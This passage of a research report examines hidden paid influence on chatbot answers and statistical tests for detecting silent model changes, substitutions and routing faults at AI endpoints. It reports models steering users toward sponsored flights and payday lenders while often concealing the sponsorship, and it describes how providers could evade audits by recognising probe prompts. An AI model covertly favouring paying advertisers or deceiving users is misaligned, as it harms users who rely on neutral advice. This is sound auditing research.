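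Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten downloadable models and two of the original 23, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran 100 trials per model in each experiment, fewer than Wu and colleagues. The downloadable models chose the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models averaged 53.0%. In another test, the customers were in financial trouble and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders. The OpenAI models named a lender or a payday loan in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000. Those counts come from a keyword search, so they include a few replies that mentioned a lender to warn against it.

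GPT-4o chose the sponsored flight less often than Maier and colleagues expected from the original results. They suspect that OpenAI had since changed the model but kept its name. That is plausible, but they could not check it, and differences between the two experiments might also explain the gap.

A test can easily miss paid influence. In one study, researchers used another model to judge whether each reply disclosed the sponsorship, but at first that judge could also read the tested model's private reasoning. The reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, so the judge counted the sponsorship as disclosed. As a result, the measured rate of concealment was only 3%. It rose to about 70% after the researchers corrected the error.

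The reproduction also found a simple defence. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the downloadable models and to zero for the two from OpenAI. With both prices side by side, the model could presumably say little in favour of the more expensive flight. However, the models in this experiment always had details of both flights. If a provider's retrieval software removed brand A before the model saw the list, the table would omit brand A but still look neutral.

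### Ads in live systems

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), by Emma Lurie and colleagues, tested the real product. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes it as a sock-puppet audit, which uses simulated accounts to see how a product treats different kinds of user. The researchers set up 91 accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, and held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, about three ads per hundred conversations. Rates vary a good deal by subject. Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026) reported a far higher rate in conversations about games among American desktop users.

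Accounts representing lower-income areas were more likely to receive ads. For each additional $1,000 in an area's median household income, the odds of receiving an ad were multiplied by 0.98. If that pattern holds across a $50,000 difference, the odds fall to $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, of their original value. The researchers could not establish why. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, or the auction may have assigned those users a different value. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

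The ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers, which is decent evidence that OpenAI kept the visible part of its promise during the first months. It is weaker evidence that the ads didn't influence the answers, since an answer can favour a brand whose ad appears in a separate box. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Ads for Agents* in November that they knew of no other audit of a deployed chatbot's ads.

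AI agents often call outside tools, such as a shop's product search, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model uses the tool's reply to write its answer, but most users never look at that reply. Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of ads in 579 of 101,363 open MCP servers (0.57%). Of the 6,499 ads they examined from tool replies, only 9.3% had an explicit sponsorship label. About 65% of the links hid where they led.

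This happens in live tools, so paid content can already enter a model's input without the chatbot's provider having arranged it. But it is rare, and the researchers examined only the tools' replies. They did not measure how often the ads or their labels appeared in the answers users read.

### Automatic detectors

Software that detects ads in chatbot answers would help users and auditors. Heineking and colleagues trained detectors on a public collection of 44,727 chatbot responses, 13,996 of which contained ads inserted by language models. To imitate advertisers trying to avoid detection, they then used different models to rewrite the ads in the test set, making them overt or covert and having them appeal to reason or emotion. They checked whether the detectors still worked on the rewritten ads.

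Detectors that locate the exact words of an ad were very effective, even after most of these changes. Simpler detectors, which could run on a phone with little computing power, were brittle. An ad blocker for chatbots may therefore need more computing power than today's browser extensions. Existing web blocklists can't replace these detectors, since the most widely used one matched only 4.5% of the ad links that Pouryousef and colleagues found in tool replies.

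Researchers inserted all of the ads in this collection, because no public collection of real ones exists. Real ads may also be much rarer, which would make a larger share of a detector's alarms false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers contain an ad, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 95 answers with ads and 198 without, so only about a third of its alarms are correct.

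A detector also recognises promotional wording but not whether anyone paid for it. A chatbot's unpaid praise for brand B may look exactly like an ad. If a payment only moves brand B from second place to first, the detector has no promotional passage to find.

### Testing whether a campaign changes answers

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that without access to ChatGPT's training data or fine-tuning, users cannot audit whether someone has subtly tweaked its responses to favour a product. That is probably true for a single user, but a team with many accounts could at least test whether answers change when an advertising campaign begins.

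Comparing answers over time is not enough to show that payment influenced them. *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, an analysis by the marketing agency Seer Interactive of its clients' data, found that the brands ChatGPT mentioned began to shift on December 1, 2025, and called this a "smoking gun". But that period included the Christmas shopping season, and OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking times on January 10, 2026. Either of these, or an ordinary model update, could change which brands appear.

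A better test would compare two groups of accounts over the same period, one where the campaign runs and one where it doesn't. If $p_1$ is the share of answers recommending brand B in the first group and $p_0$ the share in the second, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\delta=(p_{1,\text{after}}-p_{1,\text{before}})-(p_{0,\text{after}}-p_{0,\text{before}})$$

Suppose brand B appears in 24% of answers in both groups at first, then rises to 30% where the campaign runs and 27% elsewhere. The campaign's estimated effect is three points, because the brand also rose three points where the campaign didn't run.

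Free accounts, which carry ads, and Plus accounts, which don't, make a poor comparison because the two plans use different models, and OpenAI may update one and not the other. A better comparison would use accounts on the same plan and have a cooperative advertiser choose at random the regions where its campaign runs. OpenAI is already exploring regional experiments with measurement companies to see whether ads cause extra sales. Researchers could use the same experiments to record what ChatGPT recommends above the ads.

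With the usual standards of a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of answers needed in each of the four groups (two sets of accounts, before and after) is about

$$n=7.84\times\frac{\sum p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where the sum runs over the four groups. An effect of 11 points would take about 500 answers per group, and an effect of three points about 6,700, or nearly 27,000 in all. That is well within reach of a team like the one behind the ChatGPT audit. Answers from the same account or region may resemble one another, however, so a real study would need more of them and plenty of regions.

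Several things could still mislead the researchers:

| What might happen | How it would distort the result | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The advertiser cuts prices or gains new reviews as the campaign starts | ChatGPT favours brand B for a good reason | Keep prices and product data the same in all regions |
| OpenAI updates the system in some regions first | The update looks like an effect of the campaign | Start the campaign on different dates in different regions |
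| Payment improves brand B's ranking everywhere | Both groups rise together and the estimate is near zero | Also compare brand B with similar brands that do not advertise |
| Accounts build up memories and a history of ads | Later answers depend on earlier tests | Use fresh accounts and do not click on ads |
| Some accounts in campaign regions never see the ad | An effect that depends on seeing it looks smaller | Compare all accounts in each region, whether or not they saw it |

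The last remedy doesn't single out the accounts that saw the ad, because doing so would make things worse. ChatGPT shows ads where they suit the conversation, so those accounts would probably have had more conversations about buying vacuum cleaners anyway. An account can also be eligible for an ad without being shown it, as the case of AdExchanger's reporter suggests.

The researchers should also run the test on a period before the campaign, when the estimate ought to be close to zero. If they still found a clear effect during the campaign, it would be strong evidence that advertising and answers were connected, but it would not prove that OpenAI had connected them on purpose.

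### Will the separation last?

The pessimistic argument is about incentives. The writer Cory Doctorow calls the decline of online platforms "enshittification". In his account, a platform first treats its users well to attract them. Once they find it hard to leave, it makes their service worse to please business customers, such as advertisers. When those businesses also depend on it, the platform keeps more of the value for itself. Software makes this easier because a company can adjust prices and rankings constantly, and differently for each person.

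Search engines are the usual precedent for paid influence on answers. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025) describes a growing sense, with some empirical support, that advertising has made search results worse. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) thought ChatGPT's first ads looked harmless, as Google's and Facebook's first ads had. He noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add "additional formats, objectives and buying models". OpenAI has since added several.

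Early results from ChatGPT ads may increase the pressure. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the same return as Google, while one known account paid $1.72. One account is weak evidence about prices, but if returns stay this low, advertisers will want to pay less, and OpenAI will have to sell more ads, make them work better or accept less money. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that hiding an ad in the answer makes people think better of it.

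Companies also have reasons not to let advertisers secretly influence answers. Chatbots compete more directly than social networks did, and users can switch without leaving friends behind. Anthropic advertises its lack of ads, which gives unhappy customers an alternative. Doctorow himself counts competition among the restraints on platforms. Subscriptions give companies income that depends on pleasing users, and OpenAI keeps its more expensive plans free of ads. A company that secretly broke its promise to keep ads separate from answers would also risk a scandal that could cost it far more than the extra revenue.

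These restraints work well against changes people can see, such as more ads or longer waits, but less well against biased rankings, because customers can't leave over a bias they haven't noticed. Subscriptions also protect only those who pay, which is 5% of OpenAI's users according to a figure cited by Heineking and colleagues.

However, the buyers of secret paid rankings have to know about them. If a company offered better positions in its answers to 100,000 advertisers, one of them or one of its own sales staff would very likely tell a journalist. A widespread secret scheme is therefore less likely than one would expect from the incentives alone. A private deal with one large retailer would be easier to keep quiet.

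Self-preference needs no buyer, so fewer people would know about it. A change that nobody thought of as selling rankings would not need a buyer either. Suppose a provider added revenue to the signals it uses to train its chatbot, much as OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings to the signals for GPT-4o. If people were more likely to click on brand B's ad after reading something favorable about brand B, training could gradually make the chatbot describe brands that advertise more favorably. The ads would still be labeled and in their own box, and the advertisers would not know they were getting anything extra.

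## Statistical tests that show a model has changed

The third premise of the argument from opacity, that outputs alone seldom reveal an alteration or its purpose, is too pessimistic about detecting alterations at endpoints, where developers' programs reach a named model. A programmer may need years of ordinary work to notice a small fall in quality, but researchers who choose their prompts well can detect some changes from a few dozen one-token answers, at a cost of cents a year. The same methods work much less well on the chatbots that most people use.

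### What the tests compare

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a comparison of two probability distributions. The tester fixes a set of prompts and settings. $P$ is the distribution of answers from a reference, such as the same endpoint last month or the published weights running on the tester's own computer, and $Q$ is the distribution from the endpoint under test. The test starts from the hypothesis that nothing differs, so that for every prompt $x$ and answer $y$,

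$$P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)$$

The tester rejects the hypothesis that the model has not changed if the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would plausibly produce. Nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong, which saves a lot of work, but the test will flag an improvement as readily as a decline.

Statistical tests are needed even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, because an unchanged model can still give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 80 different answers from an unchanged Qwen model that was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

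The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away in the first step, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A provider's chips process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the order in which the software adds numbers depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model outputs when two are almost equally probable, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

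Thinking Machines rewrote the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. However, a speed test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, which gives providers a good reason not to do this. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and type of chips also affect the answers, and that reasoning models are affected most because an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

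### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages. They took an average of ten answers per fragment from each source, each up to 50 tokens long. For any two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which the text matched. If $k$ is this measure of similarity, the distance between the sources is

$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}\,k(p,p')+\mathbb{E}\,k(q,q')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(p,q)$$

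where $p$ and $p'$ are two answers from the reference and $q$ and $q'$ two from the endpoint. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If the sources are the same, answers from different sources match as often as answers from one source, and the distance is zero.

Each answer in the vacuum cleaner example is a single brand, so two answers either match or don't. Two answers match 51.0% of the time before the change that favours brand B and 45.7% of the time after it. An old answer matches a new one 47.4% of the time, so the distance is $0.510+0.457-2\times0.474=0.019$. The tester must then estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance that large, either by drawing many pairs of samples from the reference or by repeatedly shuffling the two sets of answers together.

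With 250 answers from each source, the test's median chance of detecting quantized models and models with a hidden watermark in their text was 77.4%. It also usually detected models that had been given a little further training, even when that training used only code and the test used only Wikipedia text. This suggests that testers do not need to guess what a model was retrained on.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to make the test harder for a provider to recognise. Their method needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, and the prompts can be ordinary questions. However, the tester needs the model's weights to generate 100 answers to each prompt locally.

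The tester then gives every answer a score. For each token in it, the local model supplies a ranking of possible next tokens, and the score is the average logarithm of the positions at which the actual tokens appear. An answer full of predictable words gets a low score. If the endpoint really runs the same model, its answer is simply one more draw from the same distribution, and its score is as likely to fall at the 5th percentile of the local scores as at the 50th or the 95th. Over $n$ prompts, the percentiles should therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard statistic, the Cramér–von Mises statistic, measures how far they are from that:

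$$\omega^2=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(u_j-\frac{j-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

where $u_j$ is the $j$-th smallest percentile. Four evenly spaced percentiles give 0.02, and four percentiles that all equal 0.9 give 0.97.

The rank-based test generally did better than Gao and colleagues' whole-answer test in these experiments, and formatting misled it less easily. One company's service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, and the whole-answer test flagged the endpoint every time. After the researchers put the space back, it flagged the endpoint 21% of the time. But the rank-based test could hardly detect 8-bit quantization, a mild form, in two of the three models. It also requires the model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can use it on GPT-6 or Claude.

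*You've Changed* describes another way to compare texts, using their linguistic and psychological features. All these methods use only the model's output tokens, not the probabilities from which they were sampled.

### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues use the probabilities directly. They send the endpoint the prompt "x", ask for one token of output and record the logprobs that come with it. After collecting several answers from each of two periods, they average each token's logprob within each period. Their statistic is the average absolute difference between the two:

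$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens in the lists, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s average logprobs in the first and second periods. A token missing from an answer's list gets the lowest logprob on that list.

With the three vacuum cleaner brands, adding 0.5 to brand B's logit has this effect:

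| Token | Average logprob before | Average logprob after | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand A | −0.408 | −0.555 | 0.147 |
| Brand B | −1.408 | −1.055 | 0.353 |
| Brand C | −2.408 | −2.555 | 0.147 |

The three differences average 0.216, so $S=0.216$. To judge whether that could be noise, the tester uses a permutation test, mixing all the answers together, splitting them into two groups at random and calculating $S$ again. With ten answers from each period, there are 184,756 ways to split the 20 answers into two groups of ten. If the logprobs normally fluctuate by just a few hundredths, only the true split and its mirror image will give an $S$ as large as the real one. The probability of such a result if nothing had changed is then 2 in 184,756, or about 0.00001. In practice a computer tries a random selection of splits. A tester who saw only brand names would need roughly 300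 answers from each period to have a good chance of detecting the same change.

The researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure sensitivity. For each open model, it includes 58 altered versions, made by training the model a little more, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The smallest alterations include one step of training on one conversation. Across five models, logprob tracking gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' test and 50% for guessing. Logprob tracking could reliably detect the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the whole-answer test could do so only when about half were deleted.

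The test costs little because each request is so short. At GPT-4.1's prices, a request with one or two input tokens and one output token costs about $0.000016, so sending one every hour for a year costs $0.14. The equivalent cost for the whole-answer test was $146.

All the methods had more trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights thousands of times less than a step of ordinary training. This matters because Anthropic listed parameter-efficient fine-tuning among the techniques behind Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

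The main limitation is that most endpoints do not return logprobs. Providers can also restrict access further. Within one hour on September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, though not through its own service.

### Border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for detecting changes at endpoints that return only text, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the most probable first token of the answer.

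If only tokens A and B matter, and A's logit exceeds B's by $\Delta$, the probability of A at temperature $T$ is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

When the tokens are tied, $\Delta$ is zero and the model picks each one half the time at any temperature. If a small change to the model raises A's logit by 0.01, A's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to 99.995%. A low temperature magnifies a tiny difference between the logits until the model picks one token almost every time.

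This only happens close to a tie. If A had been ahead by 1 to begin with, it would have won essentially every time at low temperature both before and after the change. With two tokens, the researchers' general formula for the strength of the signal relative to sampling noise comes down to

$$\text{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{T^2}$$

where $p$ is the probability of A and $d$ is the amount by which the change moves the gap between the logits. At a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter, so the signal grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. Away from a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$ and the signal disappears.

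Rounding makes exact ties between tokens fairly common, though they would otherwise be very rare. Batch effects, which spoil simple comparisons, help here because they make the output alternate between near-tied tokens. To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that give more than one answer. They sample each border input 50 times to record its normal mixture of answers, then sample it again later to check whether the mixture has changed.

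A border input might give "Yes" and "No" equally often before a change to the model, then "Yes" ten times in a row after it. If nothing had changed, the probability of ten identical answers would be $2\times(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.002. The first 50 samples are important because not every border input is evenly balanced. If "Yes" had come up 80% of the time, ten identical answers would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

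The researchers used only three new samples per prompt but tested five prompts. Three identical answers from one balanced prompt are weak evidence of a change, since they occur by chance a quarter of the time. If the prompts are independent, the probability that all five give three identical answers is $(1/4)^5$, or about 0.001.

On an expanded version of TinyChange, this procedure ranked changed models above unchanged ones 90% of the time. Running the full test every hour would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. A variant of Gao and colleagues' test reached 88% but would cost $67. The theory describes what happens as the temperature approaches zero, while the tests run at exactly zero. *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* reports that many providers' models behave differently at those two settings, for reasons Chauvin cannot fully explain. This unexplained difference is a gap in the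 theory more than in the evidence that the method works.

The four methods compare as follows.

| Method | What the tester needs | Answers from the endpoint per test | Sensitivity | Cost per year at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers (Gao and colleagues) | Text, and a reference to compare it with | About 250, each up to 50 tokens | 67% on TinyChange | $146, for one answer per prompt each hour |
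| Rank-based test (Zhu and colleagues) | Text, and the model's weights | 100, plus 10,000 generated locally | Good for whole-model swaps; poor for 8-bit versions | Not reported |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | 10 of one token | 92% on TinyChange | $0.14, for one request each hour |
| B3IT | Text, and control of the temperature | 15 of one token | 90% on the expanded TinyChange | $2.20, for a full test each hour |

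The two cheapest methods do not suit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, because these models offer neither logprobs nor a temperature setting. B3IT also requires access to the first token a model produces, even when that token is part of its reasoning, and it failed on two Amazon endpoints because they hid the reasoning. Someone testing these OpenAI models would need methods that use more answers.

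### Changes on live endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that offered versions of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with Meta's published weights at either of two common levels of precision. Eleven failed. Perplexity's failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. No audit cost more than a dollar. Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclose this and say that the company learned of the work only on publication.

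That study compared endpoints with a published standard, while Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes over time. They queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and seven providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which customers might reasonably expect to stay the same.

That proportion needs some adjustment because most of the endpoints served open-weight models. OpenAI, xAI and Azure account for 37 of the 189 endpoints and three of the changes. These three providers had about 0.3 changes per year of combined monitoring across their endpoints, compared with about 1.1 for the other seven providers, which mainly host open models. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had none in almost seven years of combined monitoring. Three changes is too few for a precise comparison, but the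 evidence gives some support to the view that large developers do not change the model behind a dated label.

The researchers asked some providers whether a change had occurred and what it was. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Neither reply confirms a particular detection, so the changes remain "suspected". At least one change may have been trivial, since the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of an update to the software that converts tokens into text.

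The B3IT trial was smaller, but one of its detections was better confirmed. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On January 29, 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights. A customer whose program kept requesting the old name would have had to read the changelog to know about the change. Two changes at other companies may reflect a similar replacement of an old DeepSeek model.

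In a later survey of 131 endpoints, the same researchers found at least one border input for 73% to 78% of them, depending on how hard they looked. So the method can cover many endpoints that logprob tracking can't, though the survey left out expensive ones.

### Testing resellers

Many developers buy access to models through resellers, also called relays, which pass requests on to other companies. A reseller can charge for an expensive model and secretly use a cheaper one. Testing for this is easier in one respect, because the tester can usually buy the genuine model from the company that made it and compare the two.

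*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a test. It uses five questions in which the model must choose from a short list, such as a set of numbers, letters or colours. Language models are poor at choosing randomly, and different models tend to pick different options. The tester stores 1,000 answers to each question from the genuine model, then sends each question to the reseller 50 times.

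A chi-squared test compares the counts for each question. For example, if 600 of the genuine model's 1,000 answers were 7, but only 20 of the 50 answers from the reseller's model were, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance is about 0.005. The researchers then combine the five results, giving most weight to the strongest, so that one question with a clear difference can outweigh four without one.

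They tried this on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, substituting each model for each of the others. The average evidence clearly separated all 240 substitutions from honest service. For the four models whose costs they analysed, the 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. The test can also estimate which model a reseller is using and for what share of requests, though they checked this only by simulation.

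*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on facts that they only just know or consistently get wrong. Models make different mistakes, so a repeated wrong answer helps to identify the model. The paper tested 28 endpoints on six platforms and found that seven were inconsistent with the models they were supposed to offer. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

Seven in 28 is a worrying proportion, but an inconsistent endpoint may still be running the right model. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its settings or instructions, their test often reported a difference. It rejected DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time when the model was told to answer directly, in lower case or in a particular data format. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable, passing at least 69% of the time after minor changes. The test therefore cannot always distinguish a reseller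 that adds a harmless instruction from one that swaps the model.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to separate the two. Their idea is that a setting such as temperature affects all of an endpoint's answers, while a reseller who substitutes a cheaper model for one request in ten produces a few answers that are odd by themselves. Using the weights of the advertised model, they calculate how surprising each answer is:

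$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For each token $t$, $s_t$ is the negative log probability that the model gives it, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of $s_t$ expected if the model had written the token. The test first adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the answers are, on average, no more surprising than expected. It then counts the answers with a $z$ above 3 and compares that count with the number produced under honest settings. In one set-up, up to seven such answers out of 200 were acceptable.

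When one request in ten went to another model, the new test detected the substitution from 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. The researchers' adapted versions of the whole-answer and rank-based tests never detected it when set to tolerate the same honest variation. But when the substitute for Qwen3.8-27B was the previous release, running on its developer's own platform, the new test detected it at most 7% of the time with long answers, even if a quarter of the requests went to the older model.

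### False alarms under constant testing

Legitimate variation can cause false alarms, and so can repeated testing. A 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for a test that is run once, but running that test every hour on 189 endpoints would produce about 227 false alarms a day, even if no provider changed anything.

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. Gao and colleagues divided their 1% threshold by three when they combined results from three sets of prompts. For continuous monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues compared each endpoint's last 24 hourly answers with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and greater than 1.0. Random noise would very rarely meet both conditions, so most of the 37 changes are probably real.

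This caution means that many real changes go unreported. The shift towards brand B gave an $S$ of 0.216, which is easy to distinguish from noise in a single planned test but far below 1.0. A larger change might also go undetected if a provider introduced it gradually over several weeks, because each day would look much like the one before. In the B3IT trial, the researchers counted only changes with at least four stable days on either side, which would have excluded a fault as short as the 16-hour one that made Grok praise Hitler.

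A sensible compromise is to run a small test regularly and, when it indicates a change, run a larger test with fresh answers. A false alarm will probably not recur in the larger test. The larger test still has to cover the part of the system that changed.

### What endpoint tests miss

All the field results above come from developer endpoints. The ChatGPT and Claude apps add the provider's own system prompt, memories and routing, which can change while the endpoint stays the same. For example, even very sensitive tests of Anthropic's developer endpoints would have missed the three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026.

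Someone could test an app by collecting its answers as text. Researchers auditing ChatGPT's ads held over 127,000 conversations through simulated accounts, so testing at a large scale is feasible. But an app normally gives the tester no logprobs and no control over temperature, and its answers may depend on the account's history. A difference between this month's answers and last month's could therefore come from the temperature or the account's history instead of a change to the model, and the tester would need many fresh accounts to rule out the history.

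Routing can make a change hard to detect even on an endpoint that returns logprobs. In the first weeks of Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. If the same fault occurred at a provider that returns logprobs, and the wrong servers' logprobs differed from the normal ones by an average of 2, which is a lot, the expected shift in the averages would be only 0.016. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the shift would be 0.32, still well below the monitoring threshold. A tester with only one account might also have stayed on a good server throughout.

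A provider can also treat certain requests differently on purpose, as Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing with requests from particular programming tools. A tester who sent "x" would not trigger such a rule. A stream of one-letter prompts asking for one token is also easy to recognise, so a dishonest provider could answer those requests with the original model. Zhu and colleagues designed their test around ordinary questions for this reason, though they had not tried it against a provider who knew exactly how it worked.

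Fable 5's original safeguard would have been especially hard to find this way because it was expected to affect only 0.03% of traffic. If a tester had sent 200 requests that resembled ordinary traffic, the chance of triggering it at all would have been only about 6%, and one weakened answer among 200 would not have stood out. A tester who had read the system card could have triggered it far more often by asking about training large models, and could have compared the answers with those from Mythos 5 if a vetted partner had been willing to help. Without the system card, testers would have had to guess which subject triggered the safeguard.

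## What outside tests cannot show about cause and purpose

A tester who detects a change still has to find out what it does to users' answers, which part of the served system it came from, and why somebody made it. The third premise of the argument from opacity covers both detection and purpose, but it is much stronger about purpose, because a company can make the same change for a good reason or a bad one.

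### Four findings after one contract

Suppose the maker of brand B announces a contract with a chatbot's provider but keeps the terms secret. Over the next month, brand B's share of the chatbot's vacuum cleaner recommendations rises from 24% to 35%. A journalist could report any of four findings about this, each requiring different evidence.

| Finding | Evidence it needs | What might still be true |
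|---|---|---|
| Something changed | A statistical comparison of answers from before and after | The change has nothing to do with vacuum cleaners |
| The chatbot recommends brand B more often | Several hundred answers to the same shopping questions from each period | Brand B became cheaper or got better reviews |
| A particular component caused the rise | An experiment that varies only that component, or a look inside the system | Staff changed it for a reason unrelated to the contract |
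| The provider did it to favour its new partner | The contract's terms, internal messages, change records or testimony | The documents are incomplete |

To establish that the recommendations changed, the tester has to decide what to count. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of whether hidden intentions escape detection, lists several forms of commercial manipulation, including the decoy, an unattractive option that makes another product look better. A tester who counts only how often brand B comes first would see a decoy's effect but might not notice the decoy itself.

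The timing of the rise makes a commercial motive more likely, but how much more depends on how often such rises happen anyway. Suppose the journalist starts by giving a 10% chance that the provider would favour its partner. Favouritism would produce a rise this large 90% of the time, and one month in five has such a rise for ordinary reasons. The chance that the provider is favouring brand B is then

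$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.2}=\frac{1}{3}$$

That is a good reason to investigate but not to accuse anyone. If such rises normally happened only one month in fifty, the chance would be 83%. A long record of how much the recommendations usually fluctuate is therefore valuable.

Outside testers can sometimes narrow down which component caused a change. If brand B's share falls back to 24% when they turn off web search, the most likely source is the retrieval software or its data. But turning off search might also change which model answers, so this test isn't conclusive.

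A randomised experiment can show more reliably that one thing affects another. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 simulated accounts on the social network X in November 2024. A language model controlled each account according to one of 14 fixed personas. Accounts with the same persona differed only in the age, gender or location that X could see. For each persona, the effect of changing one of these signals is

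$$\bar Y_{\text{changed}}-\bar Y_{\text{baseline}}$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average of some feature of the posts X showed, such as the share that were political, first for accounts with the changed signal and then for accounts with the original one. Averaged over all personas, the effects were mostly close to zero. For individual personas, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as chance would predict, and they ran in different directions. This is causal evidence that X's software responded to the signals. It does not show which part of the software responded or whether anybody at X intended it. Auditors of the chatbot could similarly find out whether a customer's location affects how often brand B appears, and they would be left with the same two questions.

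Even a copy of the system prompt might not show the purpose of an instruction. An employee could have written "prefer brand B" because of a contract or because customers return fewer of brand B's machines.

A slant can also arise unintentionally. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values affect their answers, found that Gemini was biased against Google, its developer, in an evaluation about an AI bubble. Presumably nobody at Google wanted that. If the bias had favoured Google, many people would have assumed it was deliberate.

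### One model name, two refusal rates

In June 2026, a researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview through Google's own service and through OpenRouter. Each pair of requests went out at the same time, with the same system prompt and temperature. Eleven models from different companies judged the answers. By their median verdict, the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

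The difference does not seem to be due to chance. In a repeat three days later, OpenRouter's compliance rate was again 57% by a simpler automatic count, although 36 of the 100 individual decisions had flipped. The gap disappeared when the researcher sent both halves of the test through OpenRouter.

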